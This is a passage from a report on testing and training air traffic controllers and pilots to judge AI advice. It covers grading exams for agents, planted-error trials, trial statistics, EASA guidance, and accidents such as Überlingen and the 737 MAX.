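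The written comments also helped the developers. After the first round, the assessor criticised Hawk for its short-term plans and for failing to bring some aircraft to their agreed exit levels. The team changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier, and in August every aircraft left at the right level. But the team apparently used the same three exercises again. Because the developers had read detailed comments on those exercises, they may have improved Hawk's performance on them in particular, and some of the progress may not carry over to new traffic.

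To check the grading, at least seven instructors independently assessed each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). This is well above chance, but the instructors still disagreed somewhat, so having a second person make the final judgement was sensible. The instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees.

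The team also compared its simulator with 46 runs by trainees at the college. On average, simulated aircraft were within about a quarter of a mile of the originals horizontally. In the least accurate exercise, almost 8% of aircraft exceeded the team's error limit of 2.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. The team checked by hand that these errors had not created or removed a conflict.

The exam covers only three exercises from the first stage of a controller's training, in an invented sector, with the agreements between sectors fixed in advance. More importantly for AI advice, the agents controlled the traffic alone. An agent that passes might still give advice too late for a controller to use, and a controller might still accept its occasional mistakes. It makes sense to require a pass before starting trials with operators, but the exam cannot replace those trials. Carvell and colleagues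 plan to put other agents through the exam when they are ready, including Mallard, the readable planner that Kent and colleagues are developing.

### Agreement can rise along with errors

Suppose a system gives controllers 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Without explanations, the controllers accept 80% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice.

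| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 760 | 855 |
| Right advice rejected | 190 | 95 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 15 | 25 |
| Total accepted | 775 | 880 |

Agreement with the AI rises from 77.5% to 88%, but the controllers now follow 25 pieces of wrong advice instead of 15.

The explanations lead controllers to accept 95 more pieces of correct advice and 10 more of wrong advice, so they are worth having only if following wrong advice does less than 9.5 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. That condition may hold when a controller is choosing between two equally safe landing orders, but it is unlikely to hold when two aircraft are on crossing tracks.

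Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the ability to tell right from wrong advice from a general willingness to accept it. A common measure of that ability is

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Without explanations, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.37 after rounding. With explanations, it is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. The controllers have become no better at distinguishing good advice from bad, and perhaps slightly worse. They have just become readier to say yes. A useful explanation should raise d′.

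A trial also needs a group that works without the AI. Suppose the same controllers would choose a bad solution in 20 of the 1,000 conflicts without the AI, and that they always find a good one when they reject its advice. The AI then reduces bad outcomes from 20 to 15 when it gives no explanations, but increases them to 25 when it does. A trial that compared only the two versions of the AI would not show whether either was safer than having none.

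Besides whether operators accept advice, researchers can record how close aircraft come to each other, how long operators take to respond and whether they look at the radar before accepting. They can also pause the simulation and ask where each aircraft will be in two minutes, which tests situation awareness more directly than a rating does. They need to measure performance as well as attention. One cockpit assistant that Causse and colleagues review alerts pilots when they have neglected an instrument. In a trial with five pilots, it drew their eyes to the instruments, but in the easier scenarios it slightly increased their workload and their deviations from the correct speed.

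HARVIS, another assistant in that review, advises pilots to abandon an unstable approach. Seven professional pilots flew approaches with and without it. They made more accurate and timely go-around decisions with it, but their workload did not fall. The trial measured the decisions themselves, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know.

### Planting errors

The most important figures in the invented case, 15 and 25, come from only 50 wrong pieces of advice. If the system made one error in every 1,000 pieces of advice, a team that planted no errors would need 50,000 pieces to see 50 errors. Planting errors also gives researchers a complete list of them, which HAIKU's reports lack.

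The errors should resemble those the system is likely to make. In the crossing example, the system could leave out the third aircraft, use an old wind forecast or propose a turn at the wrong time. Researchers could also pair good advice with a false explanation to see whether operators notice. Some operators should meet their first error early and others late, because an error after two hours of good advice tests something different from an error in the first five minutes.

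Multiplying the share of planted errors that controllers accept in a test by the real system's error rate gives an estimate of how often they would follow wrong advice in service. If they accept half of the planted errors and the real system is wrong in one of every 1,000 proposals, they would follow a wrong proposal about once in every 2,000. The true rate may be higher, because frequent errors in the test put participants on guard.

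The number of people who see the errors also matters. Someone who misses one error is more likely than others to miss the next, so ten controllers who see five errors each provide less information than 50 controllers who see one each. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.3, statisticians divide the number of observations by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, so the ten controllers' 50 observations provide about as much information as 23 independent ones.

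### What 300 trials without a failure prove

A developer may report that operators completed 300 trials without a single failure. If each trial has the same probability p of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, one sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

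The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. At that rate, if a controller received 100 pieces of advice a day, there would be one failure a day on average. When there are many trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

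The first row applies to Bluebird's exam, where three exercises without a loss of separation rule out very little. The assessors' comments on technique are much more informative. The second row would apply if all 12 pilots in a HAIKU trial caught a planted error. Even with that result, more than a fifth of all pilots might still miss the error.

Even these limits hold only if the trials resemble real operations. Three hundred versions of the same crossing are not 300 independent trials, and trials in which the advice is always correct do not show how operators handle wrong advice.

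A team can run the software alone through 30,000 simulated conflicts overnight, which is too many to put controllers through for each version of a system. The team can then combine the AI's error rate from those runs with the share of planted errors that operators accept, to estimate how often operators would accept wrong advice from the AI. This works only if the planted errors are like the ones the software makes, and if the simulated traffic includes the rare conditions that cause them. Hazard analysis helps with both because it looks for failures that no trial has yet produced.

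### Who takes part and who judges

Trial participants should come from as wide a range of centres and experience levels as the people whose decisions train the AI, and they should work in their usual teams. A first officer who questions the captain's choice of airport may catch an error that a pilot flying alone would miss, although two people can also wrongly reassure each other that the AI is right.

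Operators who helped design the system are useful reviewers but poor subjects for a final trial, because they already know why each symbol is there. Test pilots aren't typical users either, but they are the right people for the first flights. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that in May 2025 four test pilots flew a light aircraft with DARWIN, a digital co-pilot, through simulated emergencies near Gorizia, Italy. Such flights can show that a system works in the air, but a trial with four test pilots cannot show how ordinary pilots will respond to its mistakes.

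Kirwan points out that today's pilots can check the AI's suggestions against years of experience flying without it, while future pilots may never have that experience. A trial with veterans could therefore overestimate how well a later generation will catch errors. Developers should include recent graduates now and repeat the trial once people who trained with the system are in service.

Developers have to be closely involved while they are improving a prototype, so HAIKU puts them on the review team. They should not also decide whether it is ready, because they know which situations the system handles well and have an interest in its passing. Bluebird partly separates the roles by using hidden exercises and an assessor who did not observe the runs, but NATS is a partner in the project and also supplies the exam. For a system about to enter service, an outside body could choose the scenarios,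 plant the errors and analyse the results, with the developer seeing them only afterwards.

### When to stop

A team should decide before a trial what result would end it. If the team waits until the data are in, it will nearly always find some measure on which the system did well. Bluebird prevents this by requiring a candidate to be satisfactory in every competency, so Hawk's improvement in three areas could not make up for its grade in safety.

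For advice on conflicts, one reasonable rule would be to send the design back if operators accept significantly more wrong advice with the explanation than without it, however much they like it. Another would be to stop the test if any operator follows a planted error into a loss of separation and the display gave no fair chance to notice the error, because the team would have found a design fault and would learn little from more runs.

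Stopping early because the results look good is riskier. If a team tests for a difference at the 5% significance level after each fifth of the participants and stops at the first significant result, its chance of finding a benefit or harm that does not exist rises to about 14%. To avoid this, the team can use stricter thresholds for the early tests or test only at the end.

A team counting failure-free trials must also restart the count after changing the system. If a failure occurs in trial 200 and the developers correct the software, the next 100 clean trials test a new version. The upper limit on that version's failure rate is about 3%, not the 1% that 300 clean trials of a single version would give. If the team leaves the system unchanged and has one failure in 300 trials, the upper limit is about 1.6%.

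### Simulations lasting months

Most of these trials last hours or days, which may be too short for overreliance to develop. Kirwan suggests simulations "lasting months rather than days or weeks", in which researchers could safely watch habits form. Researchers cannot yet predict when a design will make people complacent. Kirwan asks how anyone can certify a safety-critical system if its users are likely to become complacent and the AI can fail.

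Months of use would also allow errors to occur at a realistic rate. Suppose a controller receives 100 pieces of advice per shift and one in 1,000 is wrong. The controller has about a 10% chance of receiving wrong advice in a single shift, but would receive about six wrong pieces over 60 shifts. Twenty controllers would receive about 120 in total. Researchers could compare the first month with the third to see whether controllers had stopped looking at the radar, begun to accept advice faster or become less skilled at solving conflicts themselves. To measure lost skill, they could occasionally switch the AI off without warning.

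The main objection is that 20 controllers working 60 shifts each would spend 1,200 shifts away from live traffic, and their employer may have nobody to replace them. A version that takes up less of their time might bring each controller back for one day a week, although habits may form differently when they work the other four days without the AI. The system could also run alongside live traffic and show its advice only to controllers who are not in charge of the sector. They would see real weather and real errors over a long period, but they would not have to act on what they saw.

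A long simulation also would not reproduce everything about real work. Participants know that nobody will be hurt, and over three months they may become bored or guess when researchers plant errors. The expense is hard to justify for a simple tool whose advice a controller can check at a glance. A long simulation makes more sense for systems that act unless the operator objects, such as HAIKU's runway assistant, because an operator who has stopped checking such a system will approve its mistakes by doing nothing.

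## Training operators to work with the AI before it enters service

If a trial shows that operators miss certain errors in the AI's advice, the team can change either the display or the training. Training suits some of these errors because operators who have learned how the system behaves can "compute their own explanation", so the screen does not have to show anything extra when time is short. EASA calls this latent explainability.

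### What can move from the screen into training

A fact can move into training if it stays the same from one situation to the next. Anything that depends on the traffic or weather of the moment has to stay on the screen. For the two crossing aircraft, the division might look like this:

| What the controller may need to know | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The system aims for at least 5 nautical miles | Training |
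| It never receives pilots' reports of turbulence | Training |
| It learned from few crossings in strong wind | Training, plus a warning on windy days |
| It usually delays the aircraft further from the crossing point | Training, as a tendency |
| A third aircraft is following the eastbound one | Screen |
| The plan leaves 5.3 miles at the closest point | Screen |

Knowing the AI's tendencies helps controllers decide which advice to check more closely. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pieces of advice are wrong, and that 940 of the 990 correct pieces and 5 of the 10 wrong ones follow the AI's usual pattern. A controller who knows the pattern will see 55 unusual proposals, of which 5, or about 9%, are wrong. Among the 945 usual ones, only about 0.5% are wrong. Checking the unusual proposals closely would therefore catch half the errors with little effort, but the other half would look normal.

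Knowing the system's tendencies can also mislead a controller. A controller who has learned that the system tends to delay the more distant aircraft may assume that it proposed a delay for this reason, when it was actually responding to a third aircraft. An applicant can validate the system's explanations, as EXP-17 requires, but cannot validate an explanation that a controller improvises during operations.

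EASA adds that operators may need to know beforehand how their company has customised the system. One airline might set a diversion adviser to favour airports where it has ground staff, while another might not. A pilot who changed airlines would have to relearn what the same recommendation meant.

Operators who have been told about a system's limits can still fail to remember them at the right moment. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the pilots who overlooked the traffic heading for Hanover had been told beforehand what information the system used. This suggests that operators need to practise using such facts as well as hear them in a briefing.

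### Faults that training should not have to fix

Kirwan warns against training people to operate a poorly designed system, which is a risk here because almost any design fault can be turned into a training topic. HAIKU's reviewers found that old sequence numbers could stay on the tower display after a connection failed. If this happened 200 times a year and trained controllers noticed it 95% of the time, they would still miss it ten times a year. If the display removed the numbers when the connection failed, controllers would not have to remember to check for old ones.

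In its certification specifications for the flight deck, EASA asks aircraft manufacturers first to prevent crew errors through usable design, and then to make sure that design, procedures and training together help crews manage the errors that still occur. By contrast, EASA notes that the EU regulation on air traffic services contains no requirement to consider human factors in equipment design, although a provider's safety assessment of a change must cover the people involved. A control centre can therefore rely on training to make up for a weak display more easily than an aircraft manufacturer can.

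Objective ET-02 in EASA's concept paper also makes the applicant responsible for ensuring that the system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". No one could prove that a system meets this standard, but the wording makes it hard to argue that a warning in the training manual is enough.

Another objective, CO-01, requires the applicant to state what training and skills it assumes operators will have, so the final trial should use people who have had exactly that training. If the developer coaches its participants for three days and an employer later gives its staff three hours, the trial results will not apply to those staff. The training therefore has to be ready before the final trial, not just before the system enters service.

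### Experiments on training people to work with AI

Researchers know a lot about training human teams but very little about training people to work with AI, according to a 2022 review by the US National Academies. In *Human-AI Teaming*, Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025) compared that review with the concerns of developers in the JARVIS project and concluded that research on training people to work with AI is "highly necessary".

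*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes a controlled experiment in a laboratory at Arizona State University. It compared three kinds of training for teams that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. Each of the 30 teams had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. The researchers told participants that the pilot was a "synthetic teammate", but it was a member of the research team following a script in another room. The 60 participants were 18 to 33 years old and came from the university and the surrounding area.

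Each team had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, and ten teams received each kind of training:

- Control training covered the controls, the roles and the basic procedure.
- In coordination training, the supposed AI set an example in the practice mission. It sent or requested important information after 20 seconds instead of 60, and the slides encouraged participants to share what they knew.
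- In trust-calibration training, participants learned that the AI was "still in development" and made mistakes, and that they would have to be persistent with it. During practice it was slow to reply, and a researcher told them to send the message again because it might be malfunctioning.

The teams then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went normally, but each of the others included two failures. Some were equipment failures, such as the photographer losing the flight data. Others were failures of the AI itself, which might misunderstand a message or fly towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

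| Compared with control training | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| AI failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No significant difference |
| Equipment failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Higher (p = 0.007) | No significant difference |
| Information offered for each request | More (p = 0.030) | No significant difference |
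| Trust in the AI after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.002) |

Johnson and colleagues predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and trust-calibration training with AI failures. Neither prediction was right, but coordination training did help with AI failures. Because this result was unexpected, it is more interesting but less secure, and it is based on three AI failures per team, or 30 in each group. The result for photographing targets is weaker than its p-value suggests, because every target seems to have been counted as a separate observation in the test, although training varied only between the 30 teams.

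The trust result is hard to interpret. The AI failed in the same ways in every group, but warned participants trusted it more at the end. Johnson and colleagues take this as a sign that their trust was better calibrated, because the failures did not surprise them. But the study did not compare trust with the AI's actual reliability, and a longer questionnaire on the AI's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no significant difference. The warned teams also did not overcome more failures than the control group. A controller who has learned to expect mistakes might forgive them too easily.

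The advice to be persistent would not suit every aviation system either. The drone teams had to keep correcting the AI until it did what they intended, because it flew the aircraft. A controller who gets poor conflict advice can solve the conflict by hand, and would waste time trying to get the system to revise its advice.

Coordination training seems to have worked because people copied the AI's habits. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same simulator in which a real AI agent with limited language had the opposite effect, and its human teammates began to share less information with each other. Two controllers working the same sector could also share less if an assistant gives them only terse instructions, so trials should record how much controllers talk to each other as well as how they use the AI.

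Another approach is to disturb a team's routine during training, for example by cutting a communication link, so that its members learn to find new ways of working together. Johnson and colleagues report that Gorman, Cooke and others (2010) found this prepared all-human teams for unfamiliar conditions. Johnson and colleagues designed their coordination training as an alternative to this approach but did not compare the two.

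The drone teams did not obviously get better at handling failures as they experienced more of them. Between the second and fourth missions, they became less likely to overcome equipment failures, probably because the failures became more complex. The experiment did not test training in which failures gradually become more difficult, so it provides little evidence about whether such training would help controllers. The drone task also resembled aviation only in its setting. None of the roles required a licence, and participants trained for barely an hour, whereas controllers train for years.

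### A training programme in eight steps

A training programme for licensed operators has to rest largely on judgement. EASA's guidance supports some steps but is not binding. The EU's binding regulation on controller licensing already requires refresher training, and conversion training when the safety assessment of a change finds a need for it, but it does not deal specifically with AI advice.

| Step | Main basis |
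|---|---|
| 1. What the system is for and where it fails | EASA guidance |
| 2. Supervised practice in a simulator | Judgement |
| 3. Planted wrong advice | Judgement, with laboratory evidence on trust but not on catching errors |
| 4. Work without the AI | Judgement |
| 5. Whole-team exercises | Laboratory experiments outside licensed operations |
| 6. Assessment | Licensing rules in general, judgement for AI |
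| 7. Supervised live use | Judgement, modelled on existing on-the-job training |
| 8. Refreshers and retraining after updates | Licensing rules for controllers, judgement for the AI content |

EASA wants everyone in an organisation, including top management, to learn basic concepts of AI, along with subjects such as ethics and information security. A controller about to use a conflict adviser benefits more from a short list of situations in which it performs badly, with a recorded example of each. EXP-18 adds procedures for responding to the system's own warnings. If the system reports that the wind is outside its range, the controller should already know whether to ignore all its advice or only the advice on certain aircraft.

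An instructor can test latent explainability by asking trainees to predict the system's advice before they see it. If each of 40 conflicts has four likely solutions, a trainee who guessed would get about ten right. One who gets 34 right can predict the system's advice well but may not know when it is wrong, so the instructor should also ask where each aircraft will be in five minutes and whether the advice is safe. *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity* (2024) treats the ability to project future events as essential to making good use of both people and machines.

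**Planted wrong advice.** In training, unlike in a validation trial, the purpose of planting wrong advice is to teach trainees to spot it. The instructor reveals each error afterwards and shows how the trainee could have caught it. Every known type of error should appear in at least two different traffic situations, so that trainees learn to recognise the error rather than the exercise.

The danger is that trainees become suspicious without becoming better judges. Suppose a trainee receives 90 right and 10 wrong pieces of advice before and after the training:

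| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 90) | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | 5 | 2 |
| d′ | 1.22 | 0.98 |

The trainee now accepts fewer errors, but only because they reject far more advice of every kind, right or wrong. Their d′, which measures how well someone can tell right advice from wrong, has fallen. Instructors should therefore score both rows. They should also tell trainees how often the real system is wrong and run long sessions with few or no errors. Otherwise, a trainee who has seen one error in every ten pieces of advice may distrust a system that makes one in a thousand.

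Operators should practise working without the AI because they need manual skills to take over when it fails and to check its advice when it works. New controllers should first learn to solve conflicts by hand, since controllers in the ARTIMATION study feared that trainees would copy the system's strategy before developing their own. Qualified controllers could work without the AI on one shift in ten. A controller who handles 20 conflicts a shift for 200 shifts a year would still solve 400 conflicts a year by hand.

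How quickly these skills fade is uncertain. The drone experiment could not measure this, because each team completed its training and all its missions in one session of about seven hours. An employer could measure retention by testing different groups of staff three, six and twelve months after training. If staff caught 90% of planted errors right after training, 85% after three months and 70% after six, a refresher every three months would make sense. The employer should test manual conflict solving separately, because a controller may keep that skill while losing the habit of checking advice.

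Controllers should train with the colleagues who share their sector, and captains with first officers. To see whether the person who notices a problem tells the others, an instructor could cut the AI's wind data halfway through an exercise, or have one controller hand over to another just after the AI has changed its plan. Of the training steps, this one has the most support from experiments, although they measured teamwork with a drone.

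An assessor should require trainees to reject dangerous advice and then find a safe solution themselves. A short test cannot show whether an individual does this reliably. A trainee who misses one error in five still has a 33% chance of catching all five errors planted in a test (0.8⁵). To reduce that chance below 5%, the assessor would need 14 errors. That is too many for one realistic exercise, so it would be better to spread them over several weeks of training.

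When the system enters service, each new user should start in quiet traffic with an instructor beside them. EASA recommends awareness training for instructors and examiners too. They need it because at first none of them will have used the system in live operations. Controllers who took part in the validation trials could become the first instructors because they already know the system in detail.

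Controllers may receive dozens of pieces of advice in a shift, whereas a pilot may fly for years without needing a diversion adviser. Such a pilot gets experience with the adviser only in the simulator, so refresher training is important for pilots even though real diversions are rare. Instructors can use the data that EASA wants systems to record in service to choose what the refreshers cover, for instance by checking which warnings crews tend to dismiss.

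An update to the AI can lead operators to make errors if they still expect it to behave as the old version did. Before releasing an update, developers could run both versions on the same 1,000 recorded conflicts. If the advice differs in 30 of them, and 25 of those involve strong wind, the retraining can concentrate on strong wind. If the update reverses a tendency in the advice that controllers rely on under time pressure, they should practise with the new version before it goes live, even if that tendency affects only a few conflicts a month.

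### Training and the controller's licence

For individuals, EASA places general knowledge about AI in the initial training for each licence, and knowledge of a particular system in training for the place or equipment where they use it. A student controller might learn about overreliance at college, then learn on arrival at a control centre that its AI conflict adviser handles wind poorly. A controller who moved to a centre with a different adviser would need to repeat only the system-specific training.

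In provision ORG-08, EASA asks organisations that operate AI systems to ensure that users' licences take account of AI. An employer cannot do this alone, because national authorities issue the licences. The change will have to come through the planned amendments to the licensing rules. EASA lists controllers, aircrew and training organisations among those affected.

Controller training is about to change for other reasons. Halldale's *Regulators Prepare for Controller Training Rule Changes* reported in November 2026 that an amendment to the licensing regulation will introduce competency-based training and assessment from 1 January 2029. Trainees must then show that they can do the job to a defined standard, not just complete a set number of hours or exercises. The change will apply to initial training, training organisations and air traffic control units.

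The reform suits training with AI advice. One controller may need ten exercises to learn to catch the system's typical errors and another may need forty, so a fixed course length would suit neither. Assessors who observe trainees for longer can also collect more than five responses to planted errors. Training organisations could add a competency such as "recognises unsafe advice and resolves the situation without it" to their new courses.

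Training organisations will have to prepare for the 2029 deadline and get their courses approved while EASA is still working out its rules on AI. A workshop that EASA and the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL held for national authorities concluded that the authorities and training organisations need to start talking early to be ready in time. A sensible course would leave room for AI training without naming a particular system, so that the organisation does not have to get the whole course approved again when one is introduced.

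### A teammate or a tool?

The experiments and much of the guidance refer to human-AI "teams", but people disagree over whether the word is justified. EASA's 2024 concept paper predicts that AI systems "will soon become teammates" and mentions "licensing" an AI agent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects to describing AI as a person.

Kirwan's position lies between these views. He describes future assistants as able to form goals and carry out decisions together with people, but stresses that there is no mind or understanding behind their output. He also warns that talking to a language model can feel like talking to a person, which matters where safety is at stake. Kirwan suggests that AI may stop being "just more automation", as some experts regard it, between EASA's Levels 2A and 2B, where the system begins to negotiate and share tasks with people, and the division of those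 tasks can change.

Under EASA's definitions, a Level 2A system helps operators achieve their own goals and need not share their view of the situation. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues treat interdependent work towards a common goal as a basic condition for a team. By that standard, a Level 2A system is not a teammate, although EASA's 2024 paper classes it under "human-AI teaming".

The JARVIS developers described their present systems as "a clever tool delivering information", not yet members of a team. One asked whether anyone wanted an AI teammate rather than a smart system. Their comments are useful because they build digital assistants for cockpits, control rooms and airports. However, the comments come from a 25-minute workshop whose 20 participants included managers and communication specialists. They also cover only one project's products, so they cannot show what later systems will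 be able to do.

EASA's wording has varied. Its November 2025 proposal was meant to prepare for "AI-human teaming", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA announced the new draft of its concept paper and described Level 2 as "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". This may only be a clarification, since the 2024 paper already used "cooperation" and "collaboration" for the two halves of Level 2.

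Instructors who describe the AI as a teammate could lead operators to treat its agreement as a second opinion, even when it has learned from their own decisions and makes the same mistakes. A captain may reconsider a decision when the first officer asks "Are you sure?", but a model whose parameters are fixed will usually give a controller the same advice if asked again with the same data, even if that advice is wrong. Unlike the AI, a human colleague also holds a licence and can answer for a mistake.

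"Tool" is therefore the safer word for systems that only advise, and for those at Level 2A. Employers should still run the team exercises, because a tool can change how the people around it talk to each other. At Level 2B, however, the word "tool" could lead operators to assume that the system does nothing until they use it, when it may already have taken over one of their tasks.

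## Accidents and systems already in service

Accident investigators can study how operators rely on automation when lives are at stake, a condition no simulator offers. The three accidents described here involved conventional automation that followed rules written by engineers, not machine learning. They are still relevant to AI advice because in each one people had to respond within seconds or minutes to a system whose reasons they could not see.

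### Überlingen: two contradictory instructions

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, works out their distance and altitude from the replies, and estimates how soon each will be at its closest point. At cruising altitude, about 35 seconds before that point, it tells the crew to climb or descend. Two aircraft flying at 480 knots on tracks that meet at right angles would then be about 6.6 nautical miles apart. The two aircraft's systems exchange messages so that they tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. The display marks the other aircraft in red but does not show the reason for the instruction.

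On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same level near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working at two positions. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar and his main telephone lines, so colleagues in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last 50 seconds:

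| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on TCAS advice |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
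| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the captain followed the controller's instruction. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any instructions. When the Boeing's crew reported its descent, he was busy with an aircraft approaching Friedrichshafen. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

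The BFU found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had manoeuvred against the TCAS advice. It also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in similar circumstances, after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb.

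In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is responding to TCAS, the controller must stop giving instructions that would change the aircraft's path.

This rule resolves the contradiction without an explanation. At Überlingen, a short explanation might also have helped. If the Tupolev's display had shown that TCAS was directing the other aircraft to descend, the captain might have realised why he had to climb. But he would have had to read and believe that message while the controller was telling him to descend, and a rule learned in training is quicker to apply.

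Pilots have not always followed collision-avoidance advice, however. Kuchar and Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), examined radar recordings made in the Boston area after the rule change. Only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% in the opposite direction. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they did not need to follow the advice.

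Those figures come from a busy terminal area, where pilots can often see each other, and may not apply to cruising flight. But they weaken the argument that crews follow unexplained advice reliably because they have trained for it. Airbus responded with more automation instead of more explanation, and since 2009 has offered a function that lets the autopilot fly the TCAS manoeuvre.

### The 737 MAX: a function missing from the manual

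The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in that situation by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted by itself rather than advising the pilots. It used data from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, and it could act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

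On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

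Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving from earlier 737s. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that this omission resulted from two of its technical pilots misleading the FAA about the function. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, concluded in 2019 that the lack of guidance made it harder for the Lion Air crew to respond correctly. It also criticised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. A warning that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but a software error had disabled it on most aircraft, including Lion Air's.

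Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem from its effects and use an existing procedure that switches off the stabiliser's electric motor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested this assumption in simulators without the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. The Lion Air crew had a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude while the aircraft's nose kept dropping.

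The Ethiopian crew had more information, because after the first accident Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to recognise the failure and which procedure to use. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident to MCAS and had earlier found the manufacturer's training inadequate. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was central to the accident, but objected that the final report, published in 2022, said too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to control the aircraft's speed.

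Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required changes to its design and to pilot training. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can never overpower the pilots' controls. Pilots also have to practise the failure in a simulator.

### Why accidents cannot isolate the effect of an explanation

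The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. Together with the two accidents, that makes three flights on which a false sensor reading triggered MCAS:

| Flight | What the crew had been told | Pilots in the cockpit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Nothing about MCAS | 3 | Landed |
| Lion Air, 29 October 2018 | Nothing about MCAS | 2 | Crashed |
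| Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019 | How to recognise and handle the failure | 2 | Crashed |

The table is weak evidence that a third pilot helps and information does not, because it covers only three flights, which also differed in speed, altitude and when the crew switched off the motor. An investigator can show that missing information made a crew's task harder, but finding out how many crews would have survived with it would take an experiment in which only the information varied.

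Investigators also start from accidents, so they seldom see the flights on which missing information did no harm. But they can show how failures combine. Few researchers would have planned a trial with one controller working at two desks, a disabled alert, a dead telephone line and two contradictory instructions. Developers of AI advice can use such combinations as scenarios in their own trials.

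### SMART: AI advice for American traffic managers

While EASA is still working on binding rules for AI, the FAA has put a large advisory system into service. On 21 September 2026, it started using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) for flights at the three main airports around Washington. Air Space Intelligence developed the tool under an $875 million, 12-year contract awarded in June.

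SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and staffing, to predict where there will be more flights than the airspace can handle, then recommends changes to schedules or routes. It does not tell controllers how to separate aircraft. *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the launch announcement described finding "conflicts" weeks ahead. These conflicts are cases where demand exceeds capacity, not aircraft about to come too close.

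*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes who handles the advice. Specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Controllers then handle the rerouted flights and remain responsible for separation.

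The manager who makes the decision is therefore two steps away from the tool's users. If SMART recommends moving 12 flights around a storm, the manager of the neighbouring airspace needs to know which forecast it used and how much extra traffic will arrive. An explanation on a screen in Washington is of little use to that manager unless someone passes it on.

### Objections from controllers and Congress

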